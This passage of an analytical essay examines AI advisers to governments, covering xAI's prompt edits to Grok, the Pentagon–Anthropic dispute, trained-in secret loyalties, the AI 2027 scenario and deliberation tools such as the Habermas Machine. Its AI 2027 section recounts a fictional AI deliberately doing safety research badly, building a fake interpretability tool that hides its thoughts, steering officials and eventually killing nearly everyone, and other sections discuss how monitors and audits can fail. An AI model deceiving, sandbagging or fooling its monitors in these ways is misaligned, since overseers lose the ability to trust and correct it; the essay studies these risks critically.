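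Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was getting in at the level of the underlying model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). He expected the next model to be much better. An owner who finds the prompt too weak can change the training instead, and publishing the prompt would not reveal the change.

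xAI also sold businesses a version without these instructions, and its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the prompt caused the slant. It also means that two customers can use what looks like the same adviser and get different politics.

### One edit, eighty governments

The owner of an AI adviser used by eighty countries' finance ministries could push them all toward lower carbon taxes with one edit, while a lobbyist would have to persuade each ministry separately.

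Suppose the eighty countries tax 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year between them, and the edit lowers the recommended rate by $10 a tonne. If ministers give the advice a weight of 0.4, about what volunteers gave in some of the persuasion experiments, the actual taxes fall by $4. Polluters then pay

10 billion × $4 = $40 billion

less each year. The numbers are invented, and no one has shown that xAI's edits changed any government's decision. But $10 is a small change for a climate model. In DICE-2023, raising the discount rate from 3% by roughly a quarter of a percentage point would lower the social cost of carbon from $87 to about $77. Economists disagree about the rate by much more than that, so nobody could call the new setting false.

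xAI's edits were crude by comparison. An adviser that praises Hitler gets switched off within a day, but one that recommends a carbon tax of $77 instead of $87 sounds as reasonable as before.

### Grok in the US government

The US government bought Grok despite the scandals. By September 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In December it agreed to put Grok on GenAI.mil, its platform for staff, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In February 2026 xAI signed an agreement letting the military use Grok in classified systems, where Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

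In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the department for a copy of its agreement with xAI and for details of the safeguards against leaks and cyberattacks, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). The department went ahead, and on 31 August it launched Grok for Government on GenAI.mil through Starshield AI, another Musk business, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026).

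The platform had more than 1.7 million users by then, but they had joined in the nine months before Grok arrived, so the number does not show how many use Grok. The Department of War's examples of Grok's work are supply management and market research for purchasing staff, which are very different from advising a president on taxes. Staff can also ask Google's Gemini and a version of ChatGPT. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes this as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". That would help protect against an edit by one owner if staff ask more than one model.

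### Who would notice?

The best reason not to worry is that outsiders caught every change we know about. X users spotted the February block and the May replies. Willison and others reproduced the searches for Musk's views within days, and a newspaper measured the shift to the right. Rivals also have a commercial reason to publicize such changes. After the May incident, Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly called for a full explanation, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

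Whether such people would catch a slight tilt depends largely on how many answers they can collect. Suppose an adviser prefers the higher of two carbon taxes in 50% of comparable cases, and an edit lowers this to 45%. An investigator wants an 80% chance of detecting the change and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of answers needed from each version is then about

n = 7.84 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² = 1,560.

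The sum in brackets measures how much the answers vary by chance, 0.05 is the size of the change, and 7.84 comes from the two accepted risks of error. A ministry that asks fifty questions a year about taxes asks too few to notice the change. A newspaper could ask 3,120 questions by computer, and the Times examined thousands of Grok's answers.

So a slight tilt can be detected, but only with access to the adviser both before and after the edit. The Times could recreate earlier versions of Grok because it had the old prompts and xAI sold access to the model. Journalists cannot put thousands of questions to a version that runs on a military network, and they would learn little about a version with different instructions by testing the public Grok. If the owner built in the tilt before the first government signed up, there would be no earlier version to compare it with.

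Comparing rival advisers could still reveal that one recommends lower taxes than the rest. But a difference does not show which adviser is slanted, and if all their owners want low taxes on data centres, the advisers may not differ.

The company also has to correct a problem once it is exposed. xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on 8 July, but Willison found it in Grok 4's prompt three days later. Users of a free chatbot can leave when they learn of such an instruction, but a government that has dismissed its economists may have to keep using an adviser it no longer trusts.

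### Secret loyalties

An edit to the system prompt leaves the model unchanged, and anyone who can read the prompt can find the edit. A secret loyalty trained into the model would be harder to find. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, compares a secretly loyal AI to a human spy. A government's adviser could be honest about pensions and schools and slant only its advice on electricity prices for data centres, so an auditor who asked thousands of questions about other subjects would find nothing wrong.

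Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think executives at a leading AI company are the most likely to benefit from an AI's secret loyalty, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could too. In April 2025 they thought it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing, because the training would take a lot of technical work. This protection weakens as AI takes over the development of new models, because a chief executive could order AI systems to do the work with few or no employees watching. Each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next, so a government that inspected only the finished product might be doing so years after the loyalty was introduced.

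Detection methods will improve too, and Forethought does not claim that hiding a loyalty must be easier than finding it. But auditors may have weaker AI tools than the company they are auditing, and the company may not let them see the training data or the inside of the model. In audit exercises so far, teams have often found an objective that researchers had planted in a model, but they have done much worse without such access.

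Forethought's report on coups names two other risk factors. One is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader and carries out orders that soldiers or officials might refuse. The other is exclusive access, in which a few people have much better AI than everyone else for tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and persuading the public. All three factors depend on AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025.

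An adviser commands no soldiers or drones, so the danger of an openly loyal workforce mostly does not apply to it. It would apply in part if the adviser replaced officials who might have objected, as it could in the UAE. Secret loyalty applies fully, because bad advice needs no army. Forethought itself mentions that secretly loyal systems could mislead their owner's opponents on technical and strategic questions. (An AI with aims of its own could mislead them too, without any owner behind it.)

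Exclusive access to advice also matters. A president with sole access to a superior AI strategist might use it to find legal gaps in the constitution's safeguards, while the opposition had only an ordinary chatbot.

### Governments want control too

A government can also try to decide what an AI may say. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after Grok's worst posts, President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that requires federal agencies to buy only LLMs that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) says that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, and that the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

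The government argues that taxpayers should not pay for slanted answers. The order (Federal Register, 2025) cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. It also says the government should be hesitant to regulate AI in the private market, and presents its rules as a customer's requirements. Any customer may ask for an accurate product, and a ban on deliberate slant would protect agencies from an owner who wanted to change the advice they receive.

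Critics see the order as a way to change everybody's chatbots. An article carried by techyes argues that the administration is using public money to push companies into repeating its talking points, including in consumer products. A company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to train one model that satisfies the government than to maintain two.

Neutrality is also hard to define, and here the buyer defines it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a distorting ideology. Another president could keep the same two principles and use climate scepticism as the example. No answer to a question such as the right discount rate is neutral, so an official who enforces neutrality on it would be choosing a side.

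The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic was about what a model may refuse to do. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this, and Anthropic refused. In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use it in their work for the department.

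The department argues that a company should not be able to decide which lawful military operations its software will support. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The department has also said it does not intend to use Claude for the two prohibited purposes.

Anthropic argues that Hegseth was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety. It says the law he used is aimed at hostile foreign actors, not at a supplier that openly states its terms. It also points out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

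The courts have disagreed, partly because Hegseth relied on two different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But it held that the department could reasonably fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered part of the contract (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

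Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

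The majority's general worry is reasonable, and Grok is the best evidence for it, because xAI changed how the model behaved after release. But the worry applies to every supplier, including the one whose model the department was bringing into its classified systems that same February. Requiring "any lawful use" does not address it, because a model that never refuses a task can still give slanted advice. An official who gets a refusal at least knows he has to look elsewhere.

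Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot" for how AI could concentrate power. For a global adviser, the main danger is that a government could force an owner to change the advice for everyone. Anthropic told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Another company might give in to such a threat. If it did, and the government wanted different answers about tariffs, the finance ministry in Hanoi would get them too.

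## AI 2027: an adviser no one can check

Users caught xAI's changes to Grok because they could recognise a bad answer. *AI 2027* is a scenario about an AI adviser whose answers nobody can judge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published it in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over designing their successors. The scenario has two endings, and in both the US government comes to rely on an AI's advice.

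### How the AI earns trust

In *AI 2027*, deference to AI begins inside the company OpenBrain. In mid-2027 its managers start asking a system named Agent-3 how to allocate resources and handle the government. They are sceptical at first, but its short-term advice keeps turning out well. It is less useful for decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate, because it is sycophantic. It answers political questions with the median view of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows the user disagrees, in which case it sides with them.

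Agent-3's training explains the difference. OpenBrain's researchers can reward honesty on well-defined technical tasks, where they can tell honest answers from dishonest ones, but they can't score political opinions the same way. A good record on short-term decisions is therefore weak evidence of how good Agent-3's advice on a carbon tax would be.

The President is used to people who flatter him and later betray him, and he wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. OpenBrain assures him that it has tested its systems extensively and that they are fully obedient, but he has no way to check.

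The next system, Agent-4, is working against the company. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 sometimes improves their safety research, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing the work badly. The human researchers learn of this and other warning signs and write a memo about their concerns. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the memo, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and executives to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

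### The two endings

In the first ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. By December 2027, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most do so for hours every day. It explains complicated issues better than any human adviser. Colleagues call the few who refuse to use it luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who use it outperform them.

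Agent-5 uses this position cautiously. It plays down arguments for actions against its interests, and it brokers favours between politicians. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always accept its recommendations. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but nobody listens because earlier warnings of AI disasters have not come true. Agent-5 has also built a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which passes every test but falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless. In 2030 its successor kills nearly everyone.

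In the second ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers put the same questions to isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict each other because they can't coordinate their answers. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to a design that reasons in readable English. Its later systems, Safer-3 and Safer-4, advise the government honestly. When the President and OpenBrain's chief executive ask how to deal with China, Safer-3 sets out three strategies, and the President chooses one after consulting his human advisers and the committee.

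The committee also adopts some sensible rules. All members can read each other's conversations with the AI, so nobody can secretly get its help against the others. Both major parties get equal access to it before the 2028 election.

Even so, a group of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI. They release a public version with undisclosed instructions to improve public opinion of AI. Other AIs wrote most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and the safety team cannot find out if that argument is wrong. Power goes to the AI itself in the first ending and to the people who control it in the second. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the second ending is not a recommendation.

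### How the scenario compares with reality

Kokotajlo's team has graded its own predictions several times. In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%.

METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In the newest assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that if this is right, AI's effect on the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, but they warn that they wrote quickly and may have made mistakes.

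These forecasts change a lot. At the start of 2026, the team expected AI to write code autonomously only in the early 2030s, as Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports, citing The Guardian. Ten months later, the team expected a more capable system within about a year.

The grades mostly concern technology and money, such as test results, computing power and revenue, so they don't show whether a president would trust an AI adviser. Some of the political and commercial predictions have done worse. China does not seem to have merged its AI projects in mid-2026, and the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, not the predicted three to nine. The smaller lead matters because a government can more easily replace an adviser that has close competitors. In a later variant of the scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens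 When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two companies are only a month behind OpenBrain.

### From good advice to an unused veto

The argument behind the scenario does not depend on its dates or on Agent-5's hidden goals. It has six steps.

1. The adviser outperforms a government's own staff.
2. Governments that follow it do better than their rivals.
3. An official who refuses its advice needs an excuse.
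4. Human expertise fades.
5. Other AIs take over the job of checking the adviser.
6. Officials keep the right to say no but stop using it.

Each step sounds plausible, which makes the whole chain seem more likely than it is. If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all six happening would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that evidence for one link in such a chain does not support the others.

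Programming offers some of the best evidence on how much AI helps people work, because people can test whether code works and time how long it takes to write. Even there, estimates differ widely. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees typically said that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. A METR study measured a gain of 4% to 20%, which METR considered too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. If programmers can't agree on how much AI helps them, a finance minister will find it very hard to know whether an AI's advice on pensions is better than that of the ministry's staff.

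**Success against rivals.** Nobody has compared governments that follow AI advice with similar governments that don't. An advantage from AI advice is most plausible where results come quickly, as in war or bond trading. A government that follows excellent advice on the climate might see no benefit until long after the next election. Competition between individual officials may matter sooner. A minister who can produce a costed plan in an hour has an advantage in cabinet over one who needs a week, even if the slower plan is better.

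Ministers may feel pressure to follow an AI adviser, since they could be blamed for overruling it if they turn out to be wrong. There is some evidence of this kind of blame in medicine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults judged doctors whose patients had come to harm. They were more lenient towards doctors who had followed an AI's advice to give standard treatment than towards those who had rejected it. Doctors who had rejected an AI's advice to give unusual treatment got no similar benefit. The pressure on ministers already exists in the UAE, where the prime minister grades them on how well they adopt AI.

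Evidence from medicine also suggests that experts can lose skills when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they began using it. The study only compared results before and after, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Economists' skills may also fade more slowly than doctors' skills.

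Rost cites research suggesting that a weaker AI can partly supervise a stronger one. Tools for looking inside models can pick out individual features, but they don't explain whole decisions. Computing power also limits monitoring. If OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power for monitoring, and the monitor needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4 to run, it can check only a tenth of what Agent-4 does.

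The checker may also depend on the system it checks. In the second ending, American diplomats suspect that China's AI adviser, DeepCent-2, is only pretending to be loyal. China uses older AIs to build and run an American test, which DeepCent-2 passes. But DeepCent-2 has been running security at the data centres where the test ran, so the result proves little. Rost notes that the safeguards on an institution, such as the duty to explain its decisions and the power to shut it down, normally work separately, but they will fail together if each requires people to understand the same AI.

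**A veto that nobody uses.** The last step needs no pressure or laziness, because it can follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a minister and an adviser each answer yes-or-no questions, the adviser is right with probability a and the minister with probability h, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the adviser is right with probability

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

If the adviser is right 95% of the time and the minister 70%, the adviser is right in 0.285 / 0.32, or 89%, of their disagreements. Over 100 decisions they disagree on 32, and the minister is right on only three or four of those. Unless he can tell which ones, he does best never to use his veto. If someone deliberately slanted the adviser's answer to one question in a hundred, the calculation would hardly change. Altman described this situation, in which accepting each recommendation is reasonable but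 people end up no longer deciding.

The formula assumes that the minister and the adviser want the same outcome. A good record on factual questions is no reason to accept the adviser's value judgments, so the minister may still veto those if he or she notices them. A veto can also fall out of use. Britain's monarch must still approve every act of Parliament but last refused in 1708.

### Losing control without a hostile AI

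The first ending requires an AI that schemes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI schemes. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, people keep their votes but lose much of the bargaining power that makes others consider their interests.

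Kokotajlo and colleagues expect governments to get most of their revenue from taxing AI companies. Such a government could ask an honest AI adviser how to make public finances grow fastest. The adviser might report that a new data centre would bring in more than retraining 40,000 unemployed people, because AI already does the jobs they would train for. If the government followed similar advice for twenty years, the state would end up serving its citizens badly, even though the advice was correct each time, nobody lied and no AI had the goal of gaining power.

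Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the losses reinforce each other. Voters might ask the state to restrain the companies, but by then the companies' money and AI systems would shape the news voters read and the advice ministers get. Rose Hadshar of Forethought described a similar future on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in which elections continue but parties use AI systems from big technology companies to select candidates, and the systems favour people who approve of those companies.

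This version is more plausible than the first ending because it needs fewer extraordinary events, but it still assumes that AI can replace most human work. Hadshar said she would not be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its current level. Also, states that don't need their people's work for revenue don't always neglect them. Norway earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy, probably partly because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived.

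Delegation can also be reversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats the loss of control as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain it, and points out that they may keep the power to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. An adviser used by eighty governments would most directly threaten the availability of other systems, because people would have less reason to maintain them.

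### Who gets to ask the oracle

One way to make a powerful AI safer is to limit it to answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system an oracle in *Superintelligence* (2014). It can't move money or control weapons, and people can think about an answer before they act on it. But Bostrom warns that an oracle would give enormous power to whoever controls it, and they might use it illegitimately.

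A president who wants to postpone an election could ask an oracle AI which legal argument the constitutional court is most likely to accept, which three judges are undecided, and what would persuade each of them. A treasury could ask which sequence of bond sales would force a neighbouring country to devalue its currency. The oracle would only give truthful answers, and people would act on them. Even an AI designed to have no goals of its own, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, would still pose this danger, because the goals would come from the person asking.

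The open logs in the second ending of *AI 2027* are a partial remedy. They would have shown the president's questions to the other committee members. This protects members from each other, but the committee could still agree to ask the same questions together, and the logs would not protect the public from that.

Bostrom also considers the danger that an oracle gives manipulative answers. One defence is to ask several oracles that cannot communicate and compare their answers, which is how the researchers caught Agent-4. This works best against lies that the oracles have to invent separately, and does not help if training has given them all the same slant.

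### A warning that makes itself true

An honest oracle that no one misuses can still cause harm, because its predictions may change the outcomes they are about. A traffic app that predicts a clear road, for example, can fill that road with drivers. Such predictions are called performative, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied them mathematically in *Performative Prediction*.

For a government adviser, the danger is clearest in a currency crisis. Suppose a country promises to keep its currency at a fixed rate to the dollar, and the central bank defends the rate by buying the currency with its dollar reserves. If a trusted AI publishes a warning that the rate may collapse within a year, some investors sell, the reserves shrink and a collapse becomes more likely. With invented numbers, let

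chance of collapse = 10% + 0.8 × published forecast.

Without a warning, the chance is 10%. If the adviser publishes that figure, investors react and the chance rises to 18%. The adviser corrects its forecast to 18%, which raises the chance to 24.4%. The corrections eventually settle at 50%, since 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 50%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable, because it is the best response to the situation it creates. They show that repeated corrections settle at such a point if the outcome reacts weakly enough to the forecast, which in this example means that the factor of 0.8 has to be below 1.

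The final forecast is exactly right, but the currency is now five times as likely to collapse as it was before the adviser spoke. If it collapses, people will probably praise the adviser for its warning.

Rewarding accuracy does not solve the problem. Forecasters are often scored by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a collapse counts as 1 and no collapse counts as 0. The table shows the average score, where lower is better.

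| Published forecast | Chance of collapse | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.154 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The stable forecast of 50% gets the worst score in the table. The adviser gets the best score by announcing either that the currency is safe or that it will certainly collapse, and the two score equally well. An AI whose only objective was accuracy would have no reason to prefer the announcement that prevents a collapse.

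A global adviser would strengthen this feedback, because more investors and ministries would react to the same forecast. If the factor rose from 0.8 to 1.2, the corrections would climb until collapse was certain, instead of settling at a moderate figure.

Governments could keep such forecasts secret. The IMF already lets countries ask it to remove highly market-sensitive passages from its published reports. But the people who see a secret forecast could sell before everyone else. Useful warnings may also leave an adviser with a poor record, because a forecast of a bank failure looks wrong if the government prevents the failure.

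### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind scenarios like *AI 2027*. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish advances in AI models from the useful products built on them, and both from the slower process of organisations changing how they work. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect rules and caution to make adoption especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

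They also doubt that AI can far outperform people at some of the tasks that matter most to a political adviser. An election depends on so many accidents that even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting such events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

This second argument is stronger because it challenges the first step of the chain. If the adviser in the earlier example is right 75% of the time instead of 95%, and the minister still 70%, the adviser is right in only 56% of their disagreements. The minister's judgment is then almost as good as the adviser's, and a veto is reasonable. The persuasion experiments are some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, since AI beat elite debaters at changing opinions, but the participants had little at stake.

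Slow adoption is less of an obstacle to advice than to most other uses of AI, because a prime minister can open a chatbot on his phone without asking anyone, while a factory has to rebuild its production line. Kristersson's and Lee's use of chatbots shows how quickly this can happen. But deferring to an AI is a much bigger step than consulting one. In the first ending, senior officials accept almost everything Agent-5 recommends within about six months of gaining access to it, which is one of the least believable parts of the story. Antena 3 reports that Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian that real-world inertia would delay such complete social change.

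If governments come to defer to the AI over thirty years instead of six months, they have time to notice mistakes and correct them. But a slow change can also be harder to notice. A ministry that leaves two economist posts unfilled every year may not cause the scandal that losing all its economists in one year would.

### Politicians who ignore good advice

Better advice does not guarantee influence, because politicians often reject advice they have no reason to doubt. In 2019 more than 3,000 American economists, including 27 Nobel laureates, signed a statement in favour of a carbon tax, but the United States still has no national one. Many voters dislike paying more for petrol, and a superhuman AI economist that gave the same advice would not change that.

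This is a good reason to expect an AI adviser to have less influence on famous disputes than its abilities suggest. But the economists told politicians what would be good for the country, and an AI could also tell them how to win elections. A senator who ignores its advice on carbon may follow its advice on which voters to visit, what to promise them and how to answer an opponent. Agent-5 gains influence partly by helping politicians get what they already want. In the second ending, the committee argues about what campaign help the AI may give, because its members support different candidates.

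No one has shown that AI campaign advice wins elections. If it did, politicians who ignored it would tend to lose, and those left in office would be the ones most willing to listen to it.

### Rivals who would refuse a foreign adviser

A single adviser for the whole world is unlikely as long as powerful states distrust each other. Neither China nor the United States would let an AI from the other country plan its budget. *AI 2027* assumes similar distrust in its scenario, where China relies on its own AI, refuses to let Americans inspect it, and suspects that their warnings about it are a trick. European leaders want an independent system but can't build one good enough.

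Rivalry may still make governments defer more to their own advisers. In the first ending, Agent-5 convinces American generals that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs use the same argument in Beijing. Each side gives its AI more control because it fears the other side will. A general who wants to slow down has to explain why his country should risk losing a war. The two AIs later make a secret deal at the expense of both countries. This deal is much more speculative than the arms race, because an arms race requires only mutual fear.

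Other countries would have to choose between American and Chinese advisers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the American ones on one index, though it suggests the true gap may be larger. If the gap stays small, a country without its own AI industry could get advice of nearly equal quality from either. It would have to assume each adviser might favour its home government, but it could ask both the same question and have its own economists study where they disagree.

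## The Habermas Machine and other designs that spread influence

A country that asks both an American and a Chinese AI for advice still depends on what AI companies have built. Some researchers have instead tried to limit an AI's influence by giving it a smaller job. Their systems help people find out what they can agree on, and don't recommend policies themselves.

The best-known design is the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, named the system after Jürgen Habermas because he thought rational people who debate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16.

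1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. An LLM turns the opinions into many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the machine holds an election with these predicted rankings.
4. The members rank the statements that do best, and each privately criticises the winner.
5. The LLM writes new statements that respond to the criticism. The members rank these too, then choose between the best old statement and the best new one.

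The election gives every member equal weight and keeps near-copies from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members like three almost identical statements, and the other two like a fourth. If only first choices counted, each of those three statements might get one vote, and the fourth would win with two.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers randomly picked one member of each of 75 groups, trained that person as a mediator and offered a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, though the mediators were amateurs. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

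The discussions also brought people's opinions somewhat closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about 8 points on average, which is roughly what would happen if one person joined the majority in every fifth group. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not move closer together.

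The revised statements gave minorities slightly more weight than their share of the group, but opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 representative Britons, separate groups using the Habermas Machine tended to move the same way on about half the questions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Tessler and colleagues found no clear evidence that slanted statements had caused these shifts, but their test could have missed a small slant. A government that used the machine for 10,000 groups would repeat any slant in all of them. The machine also doesn't check facts, so people who share a false belief about asylum can agree on a statement that contains it.

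Critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want debates steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of what to optimise builds in a view of what debate is for. Like the AI Economist, the machine has an objective that its designers chose, and they could instead have rewarded the statement that best explains why the group disagrees. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) answers part of this objection by defining common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation but do not necessarily believe. But a minister who reads only that the group endorsed a statement may mistake the endorsement for real agreement.

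Some people may also stay away from these discussions. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people, especially those sceptical of AI, were less willing to join discussions that an AI would run. If they don't take part, the common ground will leave out their opinions.

### Agents that speak for citizens

The Habermas Machine saves the mediator's time, but its users still have to read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago published *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a large test of this idea, mostly with simulated citizens.

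An LLM wrote life stories for invented citizens whose ages, jobs and other traits matched the proportions in the American population. Each citizen had an AI agent that interviewed them and then debated with the other citizens' agents. After each round, a separate AI called the Policy Writer revised the group's draft.

In the first 1,000 debates, the agents wrote rules for swarms of AI agents, and every debate ended in the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To create real conflict, the researchers made the agents divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, spending on limits to government surveillance left less money for enforcing consent to the use of personal data.

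They ran 5,947 of these debates and randomly varied the agents' instructions and which of five LLMs each agent used. They measured how close the final budget came to what each citizen had wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences.

If a citizen wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 but the group gives 25 to each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

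Citizens got more of what they wanted if their agents wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific amounts or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than agents on any of the other four models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not clearly differ. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five Gemini models, the differences between models were smaller.

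The experiment assigned models to citizens at random, so the citizens' own views cannot explain these differences. The experiment doesn't show why Claude did better. Claude may argue better, or its style may suit the Policy Writer, which always ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Real people might also give their agents instructions the researchers didn't test.

Whoever picks the models therefore has some control over whose wishes prevail. If a city let residents bring their own agents, those who could pay for the best model might get more of the budget. If officials assigned the models, they could give the more influential ones to neighbourhoods that vote for them, and residents who read the debate would probably not notice. The city could give everyone the same model, but then the supplier could change every resident's agent with one update. Random assignment would favour no neighbourhood on average,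 though some residents would still get weaker agents.

The Policy Writer also concentrates influence. Models from five companies took part in each debate, but one Google model wrote every final budget. Anyone able to change that model's instructions could bias the results without changing any citizen's agent.

Anthis and colleagues also tried simpler versions with 746 Americans. On a scale of 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 when they debated with four AI agents themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. People changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent represented them, perhaps because they didn't hear the arguments. One participant felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

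### Who decides the themes?

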